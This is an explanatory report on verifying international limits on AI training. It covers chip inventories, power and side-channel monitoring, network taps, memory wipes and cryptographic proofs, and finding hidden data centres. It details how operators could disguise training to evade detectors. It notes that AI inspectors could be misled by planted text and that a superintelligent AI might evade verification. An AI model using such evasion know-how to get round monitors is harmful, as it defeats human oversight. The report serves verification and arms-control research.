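The draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would rule out training runs as large as some that companies have already done, though existing models could keep running. The treaty would also restrict research that could make training more efficient, because otherwise a run below the limit might eventually produce a dangerous model.

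The limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites makes sense given these thresholds. If each H100 performed 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴. A thousand would need about 23 days, so a country that secretly removed that many from its declared data centres could break the ban within a month. Inspectors would therefore need samples large enough to detect a loss of that size across the whole country. They would not need to detect the loss of ten chips, because ten would take more than six years to do the same work.

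The limit also makes a violation easy to prove, because inspectors who found 500 chips in an unmonitored building would not need to know what the chips were doing. But the calculation assumes that small groups work alone. If 100 owners each kept 16 chips legally and linked them over the internet, the 1,600 chips could in principle reach 10²⁴ operations in about two weeks. In practice, slow connections would make this take longer, although Scher and Thiergart expect researchers to get better at training across distant sites. An agreement might therefore also need to limit the total number of chips outside monitored sites.

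Moving chips into a few sites would be expensive and disruptive, but it would solve part of the counting problem. Inspectors could record every chip as it arrived, instead of relying on a sample, and cameras could monitor the chips after that. Chips might still disappear on the way to these sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest that drones from several countries could follow shipments of new chips to their destination, and the same method could work for old ones.

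Under the draft treaty, existing chips would be found using sales records, mandatory reports, intelligence, electricity data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips, which the treaty's drafters think is probably necessary for reliable monitoring. They hope tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later reduce the number of inspections.

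Plan A puts more weight on audits of companies. According to Astral Codex Ten, chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell their chips. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. The chips would eventually carry software that let either government stop them. Ordinary phones and laptops would be exempt, because a secret project would need an estimated 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and laptops to train one leading model.

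Under this regime companies would keep developing more capable AI until the mid-2030s. The two governments would then pause development at about the level of the most gifted humans and use those systems to work on safety, with superintelligence following around 2040. According to the plan, an agreement that lasted much longer would probably fall apart. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. Starting at home might also give American regulators practice in counting chips before Chinese inspectors arrived.

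Plan A's supporters call the agreement "trustless", meaning it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman replies that the parties would still depend on inspectors, monitoring equipment and people to settle disputes, and points out that Plan A's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Astral Codex Ten says the technology for monitoring data centres could be ready in one to two years. Both claims could be true if too few people have worked on it so far. The 98.5 per cent estimate also calls for caution, because it is a forecast of how well an inventory would go.

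*Additional research for Plan A* reports another problem, raised by Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI strategy. Plan A holds AI back partly by restricting what companies do with their chips, while the number of chips keeps growing. Davidson calls the extra computing power "dry tinder", because a government that left the agreement could quickly switch it to the forbidden research. Even if inspectors had counted every chip correctly, they could not stop this unless the remote off-switch worked. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests that a version of the plan could rely mainly on limiting the amount of computing power, and that this would be easier to enforce.

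## Checking what a data centre is used for

Inspectors who have counted every chip in a data centre still do not know what the chips are doing. Training and inference both consist of vast numbers of multiplications and additions, and an operator can switch the same racks from one to the other by loading different software. The servers, cables and cooling pipes look the same in both cases. A chemical inspector can look for corrosion-resistant reactors or test a sample for a nerve agent, but someone walking through a server hall has no comparable clue.

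Inspectors could read the code running on the chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that this would need no new technology, but code and model files show how a company builds its AI, and a government might guard them as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. Most proposals therefore try to check what the chips are used for without revealing this information to inspectors, much as managed access protects sensitive information at a chemical plant.

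### Three rules an agreement might set

A rule that chips must stay switched off is the easiest to check. A hall of 10,000 H100s draws about 13 megawatts when running and almost nothing when off. Inspectors could read the meter, look for backup generators and perhaps use thermal cameras. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could set this up in less than a year. But the owner loses all use of the chips, and cutting the power to a whole building may also stop ordinary computers that people depend on.

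Under an inference-only rule, the owner could keep serving customers, but inspectors would have to tell inference from training, and the line between them is not always clear. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempted answers and the developer then trains it on the better ones. Producing the answers is inference, so a data centre that only did inference could still contribute to a training run elsewhere.

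A limit on the size of training runs is the hardest of the three to verify, because inspectors must also measure how much training took place. The usual approach is compute accounting, in which the operator explains enough of its chips' time that too little is left over for a violation. The draft treaty, for example, bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, which would take about 556,000 chip-hours at 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator accounted for 99 per cent of them, the remaining 72,000 would be far too few for a violation that month, but after eight months the unexplained hours would add up to enough for a banned run.

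The accounts are also hard to make exact. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so they do more work than the finished model seems to require. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator might exploit this difference.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six largely independent ways to check projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. They call them layers because each could in principle verify compliance by itself and would also make up for weaknesses in the others.

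| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | The supplier may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments test whether the declared work adds up to the total | Technical problems remain, and the analysis needs separate trusted computers |
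| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors compare what different staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Outsiders find the evidence hard to check |

If three layers each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, and their failures were unrelated, together they would catch it 87.5 per cent of the time. But their failures may well be related. For example, a flaw in the computers that analyse both the tap data and the sensor data would weaken two layers at once.

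Baker and colleagues think states could begin using the three layers that rely on people fairly quickly. They expect that a determined state could get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

### Power readings

Training usually makes a data centre's power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm, because thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second. Inference for many separate users does not produce this rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on the supply to a whole facility. When the operator was not trying to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings taken only twice a second, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

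They then tested eight disguises, and only one defeated the method. The strongest form of that disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computation to produce an equally good model. However, the power readings were simulated, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also cause false alarms.

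A sensor clipped around the supply cables of a single chip picks up much more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded one Nvidia H200 running 17 language models and 25 other kinds of job. They could tell training, inference and other work apart 97 per cent of the time. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. A detector not trained on the hardest disguise identified it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and an extra test raised that to at least 98 per cent. Inspectors would need physical access to install such sensors, and Gargiulo and Kulp think inspectors would probably have to monitor the sensors continuously on site.

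Inspectors could instead record what permitted work looks like and investigate anything that differs from it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 chip with a small model. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would then have to combine readings from many chips before acting.

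This method depends on the accuracy of the reference recording. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the monitor gives constant false alarms, which inspectors would notice. But the monitor may miss forbidden work, without any sign of a fault, if work of that kind was included in the recording. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording, with enough access to the code to confirm what the chips were running, and repeat it whenever the operator made major changes. Scher and Thiergart proposed temporary access of this kind in 2024.

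Power is a much poorer guide to how much computation took place, because the energy that an operation uses depends on the data, the number format and the chip's voltage. The most work that an operator could hide is

hidden operations = (uncertainty in the energy for declared work + uncertainty in overhead energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose a declared job could use anything from 80 to 100 megawatt-hours, and the energy for cooling and idle equipment is uncertain by another 5. If the job used 80 and the cooling and idle equipment used the least they could, the operator could use 25 megawatt-hours for something else and the total would still be consistent with the declared job.

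Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these uncertainties on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, inspectors with only a power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work might use a number format that the chip processes faster. A real operator might not be able to hide that much, but the researchers found a way to hide at least 41 per cent. If inspectors could also re-run the declared work and observe the chip's operating settings, the worst case would fall to 5.9 per cent. In a cluster of 10,000 H100s, that would equal the work of 590 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days.

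Power readings are therefore better for checking an inference-only rule than a limit on the size of training runs. They also expose less than code does, but researchers have used similar signals to recover parts of a model's design, so an operator would want to control who saw the raw recordings.

### Limits on the links between racks

Chips that train a large model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Inference needs much less communication, because a small group of chips can hold the whole model and send out only its answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow links to everything else.

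If each pod could send 10 megabytes a second, it could send 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at four bytes each. An update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send, whereas ordinary training exchanges updates every few seconds.

Inspectors would check the cables and switches, install cameras that would show any later changes to this equipment, and return at unpredictable times. They would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could do this in less than a year, mostly with existing technology, and rated it among the most effective options if an agreement came soon.

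The limit would obstruct some permitted work, such as generating video, which involves sending out far more data than generating text. It would also work only as long as training needs fast links. If researchers learned to compress updates a hundredfold, each would take about 17 minutes to send, and training methods that exchanged updates less often could work at that speed.

Slow links between pods would also not prevent training inside a single pod. At the rate assumed for the draft treaty, a pod of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about six months. An agreement with a threshold that low would need smaller pods or another check on what happened inside them.

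### Network taps and recomputation

With recomputation, inspectors test the operator's own account of its work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how this could work between rival governments:

1. Network taps copy the data entering and leaving a group of servers and turn it into hashes, which are short codes that change completely if any of the data changes. Inspectors receive only the hashes.
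2. The operator keeps the original data and a list of what each part of it was.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside the data centre.
4. Those computers run the declared job again and compare the result with the recorded output.
5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

The operator cannot rewrite the record after learning which part the inspectors have chosen, because the new data would not match the old hash. Inspectors can also re-examine old records with better software, so a cheat would have to evade future methods of analysis as well as current ones.

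Neither government would trust a processor supplied by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) therefore proposes that processors from both sides calculate the hashes and check each other. In Cankaya's design, the sealed room would hold at least three computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and would release a verdict only if their results matched. Simple glass-fibre splitters would send the same data to all the computers, and either side could examine the splitters under a microscope.

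All this would require a lot of people on site. They would have to track who entered and which machines each person touched, guard the perimeter and the cables, and take randomly chosen parts away for testing. They would also watch for radio or sound signals that might carry data past the taps. The arrangement would be closer to the permanent post at Votkinsk than to an annual inspection. Cankaya nevertheless wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

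One difficulty is that two runs of the same AI job may give slightly different results even when the operator is honest. Chips round their numbers, so the order of addition matters. If a chip kept only three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 would come to 100 when added from left to right, because each 0.4 would be lost to rounding. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and the total would round to 101. An operator could blame a suspicious mismatch on rounding, or hide information in the small differences.

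*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a checker can reproduce inference exactly if it knows the relevant details, including the chip type, the software version, how the operator divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. The checker does not need identical chips, and the operator does not have to slow its own work. But the software for reproducing the results was a proof of concept, tested on a model with four billion parameters and not optimised for speed.

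*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) instead accepts small numerical differences. It splits inference or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) into blocks that a customer can check separately. This is practical for a customer who wants to know whether a supplier did the work it charged for. If rival governments used this method, accepting small differences would leave more room to hide information.

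Inspectors can reduce the amount of recomputation by sampling, as they can when counting chips. If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, about 3,000 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, whatever the size of the data centre. But 0.1 per cent of a larger data centre's records covers more computation, so inspectors enforcing a fixed limit will need more checks as data centres grow.

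Recomputation can confirm that a declared job produced the recorded data. It can't show whether the job was allowed, or whether the chips also did other work whose results never passed through the taps. Cankaya thinks shielding, filters and jamming could limit secret signals to around a kilobit a second, which would make it impractical to smuggle out a large model. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model stored at eight bits per parameter would take about 250 years to send. An operator worried about spying by the inspectors' equipment would find the limit much less reassuring, because the equipment could send a 3,000-character description of a new training method in 24 seconds.

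Training is harder to check than inference because taps would have to surround the entire cluster or monitor its fastest internal links, and inspectors would need saved copies of the model from many points in the run. Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take one to five years to develop a way to re-run parts of a training run in a data centre that both sides trusted.

### Memory wipes

Training changes a model gradually, and the chips must store the changes as they go. If operators regularly erased every machine and reloaded only approved models, a hidden training run would lose any progress it had not sent elsewhere. Wipes would therefore be most useful together with slow links, which would limit how much a run could send out between wipes.

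Inspectors would need proof that the operator had erased everything. *Memory Wipes*, by the engineering company Amodo Design, describes a method in which the operator fills the memory with numbers calculated from a code that the inspectors supply. The inspectors then ask for the numbers at random locations and set a strict time limit for each answer. A machine that had kept secret data in some of those locations would have to recalculate the missing numbers. The company assumed a limit of one millisecond, in which the main processor could do about 41,000 steps of the calculation. It designed the test so that recovering a missing number took at least 65,536 steps.

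The company first tried the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and wiped more than 1,900 of about 2,000 megabytes of working memory and all of an attached drive. It then ran tests on a server with Nvidia H200s and estimated from them that wiping the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes.

Disks were much slower. Filling a one-terabyte drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. By extrapolation from that one drive, a GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage could take more than 24 hours, though the company hopes to shorten the time by writing to several drives at once.

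Some memory is always left unwiped, because the machine needs software to carry out the wipe. Amodo Design expects this to be less than a gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes) in total, but it has not yet worked out how to wipe network switches. The 43-minute version skips the disks, which would leave terabytes unwiped, so the operator would have to move the disks out of the racks and let inspectors control what data came back from them. The operator would also have to wipe connected machines at the same time, so that data could not move between them.

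A daily wipe of 43 minutes would take up 3 per cent of the chips' time. But *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that wipes would have to happen every few minutes to slow training substantially without help from other methods. On present estimates, each wipe takes far longer than that. The method does have the advantage of exposing nothing about the models, because inspectors see only the numbers that replaced them.

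### Functions built into chips

Some Nvidia chips already have a feature called Confidential Computing, which runs a program in a protected area. Such systems can issue a signed statement of which model and software produced an answer, and an inspector could check the statement without seeing the user's question. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates this as a "near-term" option for inference and estimates that companies could comply within two to three years if a regulator demanded it. But Amazon's and Google's main services for running AI models do not offer such statements to customers, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not document confidential inference.

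A domestic regulator might trust the chip's maker, but a rival government probably would not, since some alterations to a chip are almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Cankaya adds that nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The working paper therefore advises against attempting this with AI processors.

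Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about putting a simple secure processor next to each AI chip, inside the kind of tamper-proof case they also propose for locating chips. The processor could record what is in the chip's memory, limit which other chips the chip communicates with, or require a licence that an international body renews regularly. They estimated this would take two to five years. Makers could also design chips that are very bad at training, which might take one to four years. Some inference chips already on sale may be limited enough, but engineers could probably adapt others for training.

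These functions would reduce inspectors' work at the data centre but increase it at the chip plant, where they would have to confirm that every batch matched the agreed design.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An operator could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the model secret. In principle, this would remove the need for a sealed room of trusted computers.

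The proofs take much longer to produce than the work they cover. According to Cankaya, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The pass itself requires about 5 × 10¹³ operations. The same chip could do these in roughly a third of a second at half its top speed, so the proof took more than 2,000 times as long.

Checking only a sample of records makes even this overhead manageable. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the 3,000 checks needed to detect a 0.1 per cent rate of false records would take one A100 about 28 days, or 100 of them less than seven hours. A large data centre could spare that much computing time, although today's leading models are much bigger and would take longer to check.

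Cryptographic proofs are getting faster, but the published times are sometimes incomplete. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test material, and the developer proves how well the model does on it. The paper reports proof times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, but these times cover only some of the model's operations. The proof leaves out the training steps, so it can support a claim about the result of training but not about how much computation the training used. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* describes early results from another system, Attestable, on a 31-billion-parameter model. An inspector could check each proof in under 0.7 seconds, but the announcement does not give the time the operator would need to produce one.

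Rounding is a problem here too, because the proofs work with whole numbers while AI chips use rounded decimals. Nobody has yet shown how to reproduce a chip's exact rounding inside such a proof. Common methods also require the operator to reveal the model's general structure, such as its number of layers.

Most importantly, a proof covers only the job that the operator chooses to declare. Inspectors would still need taps, meters or wipes to show that the chips had done nothing else, and they would need people on site to guard that equipment.

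### AI systems as inspectors

A computer can easily check whether a model is on an approved list, but it takes judgement to decide whether a program is disguised training, or whether a model's answers helped with a forbidden project, because that depends on what they were for. Cankaya expects inspectors to screen millions of jobs a day, far more than people could read. An AI system could read the operator's code and records inside the sealed room, report only whether they show a breach of the agreement, and then have its memory erased.

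Early versions exist. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which Anthropic's Claude read records of a chip's power, memory use and temperature, judged whether the chip was training or running a model, and gave its confidence and reasons. Another system, Agentic Witnessing, reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

Restricting answers to a few fixed options limits how much information can leak. A choice among four options carries at most two bits, so 1,000 questions could reveal no more than 2,000 bits. That is far too little to describe a model, but it might be enough to give away a few valuable facts. The two sides would probably have to agree on the questions and on how many the inspectors could ask.

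The inspecting system would also have to resist deception, because the operator writes the material it reads and could include text meant to mislead it. Each government might suspect the other of training the system to favour its own side, so each might have to bring its own system and compare the verdicts. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the verification methods now under discussion would withstand a superintelligent AI's attempts to evade them.

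### How ready the tools are

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments can often use physical access where the technology is immature. If nobody has a secure way to classify workloads remotely, inspectors can read the code, check the cables and install cameras. On this view, governments could verify many kinds of agreement soon if they were willing to open their data centres to inspectors, even though most of the technical methods need years of research.

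In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, drew a less encouraging conclusion from similar facts. It wrote that governments wanting a reliable agreement today would probably have to accept large-scale inspections or shut data centres down. It fears that without better tools, an agreement to control the pace of AI development would in practice become a pause. IFP wants tools that would let governments restrict only the most dangerous work.

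The two agree that a deal made now would depend on inspectors' access. They differ mainly on whether access is enough, which depends on the rule being checked. Access can substitute quite well for technology if the rule is that chips must stay off or that pods may have only slow links. It is a weaker substitute when the rule limits the amount of training, because an inspector who has read a program must still establish, month after month, that the chips ran only that program, and reading more code does not prove this.

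*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out the standards that would give its author confidence: wipes every few minutes, checks that account for more than 95 per cent of the computation, or recomputation that cuts the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01 per cent. The author knew of no prototype that met any of them. Many of the encouraging results from 2026 come from simulations, single chips or small models. The researchers also usually designed both the disguise and the detector, and a government with much to gain might think of better disguises.

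IFP counts barely 50 people worldwide working on the problem, even on what it calls an optimistic measure. A workshop in May 2026 drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, but it covered the broader question of how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems.

Equipment is also scarce. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, so IFP proposes that companies and the US government share test hardware. IFP would then hold a contest in which each team ran a small cluster (under one megawatt) under a mock agreement. Teams could win prizes for breaking the agreement without getting caught or for proving that another team had broken it.

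IFP also wants companies to build a complete pilot data centre designed for verification, probably after several smaller attempts. Testing taps, meters and proofs separately cannot show whether they work together at a reasonable cost, or how often ordinary faults would look like cheating. Intelligence agencies would try to defeat the pilot before any government relied on it.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a smaller project with similar aims. Over 18 months, one group builds verification equipment and another tries to break it. The first design combines limits on network traffic, checks on which model the chips have loaded, and secure hardware that signs power readings.

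## Finding sites that nobody declared

Taps, meters and memory wipes work only at data centres that inspectors know about. The argument's fourth premise is that undeclared capacity stays small or that somebody finds it in time. To find a hidden site, inspectors need a clue about where to look and the right to go there. In several of the best-known cases, they had a clue but could not get in.

### North Korea and the special inspection

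The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets the agency ask for a special inspection if a state's reports and the agency's routine visits do not provide enough information. The state is supposed to agree with the agency on which extra places inspectors will see. If the matter is urgent, the agency's board can call on the state to act at once.

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the plant and analysed the dust. The mix of isotopes, which changes as plutonium ages, pointed to three operations in three different years. American satellite images also showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that looked like undeclared stores for waste from the separation. By measuring that waste, inspectors could have worked out how much plutonium North Korea had really separated.

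The agency asked for a special inspection of both places in February 1993. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites, and in March it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, which urged it to comply but imposed no penalty. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze the plutonium plant under IAEA monitoring and put off the question of the waste for years. In December 2002 North Korea expelled the inspectors, who never measured the waste, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

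Inspectors caught the false declaration within months by taking samples at a declared plant. An inventory of AI chips could produce the same kind of clue if some chips were missing. The agency has carried out only one special inspection, in Romania in 1992, at the new government's invitation.

### Wider access after Iraq

The Additional Protocol, a model agreement from 1997, is meant to make visits to unfamiliar places more routine. States that accept it report much more, including research that uses no nuclear material and the workshops that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can then ask for complementary access, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at a nuclear site and want to see another building there. They can also ask to take samples at a place the state has never declared. If the state cannot let them in, it must try to satisfy them another way, such as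 by letting them sample next door. The protocol is in force in more than 140 states.

A state that objects can delay an inspection well past the notice period. In January 2020 the agency asked to visit two undeclared places in Iran, which was then applying the protocol. Iran refused until late August, so access that should have taken a day took about seven months. Inspectors still found particles of processed uranium at both places, from work that Iran had apparently done in the early 2000s. Chips leave no such residue, so an inspector who reached an emptied data centre seven months late might find power cables and cooling pipes, but nothing to show what the computers had been doing.

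### The challenge inspection that nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection is a stronger right on paper. Any member can ask the OPCW to inspect anywhere in another member's territory, and can send an observer with the team. The accused government has no right to refuse. The 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or outside the convention, but only if three-quarters of all its members (31) vote to do so within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

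The timetable runs from the team's arrival in the country:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The OPCW tells the government which site the team will inspect |
| Within 12 hours after | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| Within 36 hours after | The host brings the team to the edge of the site |
| Within 108 hours after | The team gets inside |
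| Next 84 hours | The inspection, under managed access |

A host that uses all the time allowed can keep inspectors outside for five days after the warning, and can spend much of that time arguing about the site's boundary.

No government asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years, although the United States has publicly accused Russia and others of breaking it. Diplomats and researchers have offered several reasons. An inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and help the accused. The accused might demand an inspection in return. The request could reveal how an intelligence agency found the site. Governments can also raise their questions privately. And every year without a request makes the first one look more hostile.

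An AI agreement could reduce this problem by giving each party a yearly quota of short-notice visits to places of its choice. The INF Treaty had such a quota for listed sites, and a visit to one implied no accusation.

### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Foreign ships had taken the declared chemicals away by June 2014.

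The OPCW then set up a team to judge whether the declaration was complete. Its members interviewed officials, visited sites and took samples. Over the next ten years they raised 26 issues and settled seven, while Syria amended its declaration at least 17 times. For example, Syria had declared that it never used one plant, but the team concluded that Syria had used it for nerve-agent weapons. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible.

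The main difficulty in Syria was finding what had not been declared, rather than gaining access. A special decision in 2013 had allowed any member to name a suspected Syrian site for inspection, under easier conditions than for a challenge inspection. The inspectors knew that the declaration was false, but they did not know where the missing items were. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW suspected that the programme had involved more than 100 sites, including laboratories and stores as well as factories.

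Inspectors could face the same difficulty with chips. They might establish in the first year that 20,000 were missing and still be asking about them ten years later.

### What a hidden fab or data centre would give away

A secret chip plant and a secret data centre would leave different traces.

| Trace | Hidden fab | Hidden data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | A very large, specialised building that takes years | A large hall, or rooms in an existing building |
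| Power | Heavy and constant | About 13 megawatts for 10,000 H100s |
| Cooling | Chillers, plus ultra-pure water and chemical waste | Chillers or cooling towers, unless the heat goes into water |
| Equipment | Lithography machines from very few makers | Servers, switches and transformers from many sellers |
| Staff | Thousands, many with rare skills | Some technicians, with the developers elsewhere |
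| Purchases | Continual: wafers, gases, chemicals, spare parts | Mostly made before it opens |

The last row may matter most. A fab needs a steady supply of wafers and spare parts to keep making chips, so its suppliers have a chance to notice it every month. A data centre's chips are bought once. After that, it needs electricity and occasional repairs, and it can run without an internet connection.

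Wasil and colleagues suggest watching customs and financial records for the purchases, but also list ways to defeat each method. A state could make the chips at home or buy through shell companies. It could put the data centre underground or inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment looks normal, and pump the heat into a lake or the sea.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that infrared satellites might recognise a working data centre because the building stays at nearly the same temperature all day. It also notes that states already have instruments for detecting underground construction. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), it is unclear whether anyone could build underwater data centres big enough to train leading models, and nobody had seriously investigated how easy they would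 be to detect. Baker and colleagues add that few companies have experience building them, so a government that hired one of these companies would create new witnesses.

Witnesses are a problem for any secret project. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, without Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. If each of 300 people had a 0.5 per cent chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one would talk is

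1 − (1 − 0.005)^300 ≈ 78 per cent.

With 30 people it would be 14 per cent. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce how many people AI development needs, and AI already writes most of the code at leading companies. Governments can also choose loyal staff and watch them. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands, yet Britain and the United States learned much of what they knew about it from one defector in 1989.

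### What satellites can see

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested how much an analyst can learn from commercial satellite images. The analyst looked for a data centre's typical parts: a big pale hall with a flat roof, electrical substations, rows of backup generators, and cooling equipment with visible fans. Spotting most of these requires images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. The study then applied the method to two sites.

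In October 2024 the developer Khazna announced that work had begun on a 100-megawatt data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and a free, low-resolution image from the day before confirmed it. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed bare ground where part of the building should have been, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images gave outsiders a reason to question its claim.

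The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had said that one of its substations would supply 150 megawatts. The analyst saw another of about the same size, inferred a similar capacity, and was roughly right. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much looser, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts when the site's published capacity was 300. Photographs from an aircraft also showed 35 gas turbines, but xAI had permits for 15. xAI removed the extra ones after local residents complained.

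The images could not show the chips or what they were doing. Clouds can block the view, some data centres have no visible cooling equipment, and the power plant may be many kilometres away. The study also covers only sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones can sit inside ordinary buildings.

More importantly, the analyst already knew where both sites were. The Federation of American Scientists warns that it may be impossible to find even a very large data centre from scratch, because the buildings look generic. A government could afford the images. At the lowest price the study gives, $15 per square kilometre, one set covering all of China would cost about $144 million. The hard part would be picking out one warehouse-like building among hundreds of thousands.

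Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* is more optimistic about finding the largest sites, because their enormous chillers are hard to hide. The sites it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach one gigawatt after construction starts, which gives analysts many chances to photograph them. But according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI also uses building permits and other local documents, which a government hiding a data centre would not publish.

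Satellites therefore seem better at checking a declaration than at finding what it leaves out. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to look for undeclared sites using images, informants, intercepted signals and records of the chip supply chain. It compares this to how the agencies already track nuclear material in support of the IAEA.

### How much computing could stay hidden

The AI Futures Project estimates that under Plan A, China could secretly have between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power when the agreement starts (an 80 per cent range). This assumes that China begins diverting chips a year earlier and does so competently, and that the United States carries out its part of the plan competently.

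The 0.1 per cent figure is the optimistic end of that range. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so 0.1 to 1.4 per cent would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The project's median was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that the United States finds the secret project. One branch of the scenario uses 500,000.

The estimate also covers only what China could hide without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. American officials might strongly suspect a violation and still be unable to prove it, as happened to the inspectors in Syria.

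The problem can look smaller than it is when measured as a share of the world's total. IFP puts the American advantage in AI computing at about ten to one. If China has a tenth of the world's total, 1.4 per cent of that total is 14 per cent of China's. Astral Codex Ten makes a much stronger claim, that the plan accounts for at least 98.5 per cent of China's own chips.

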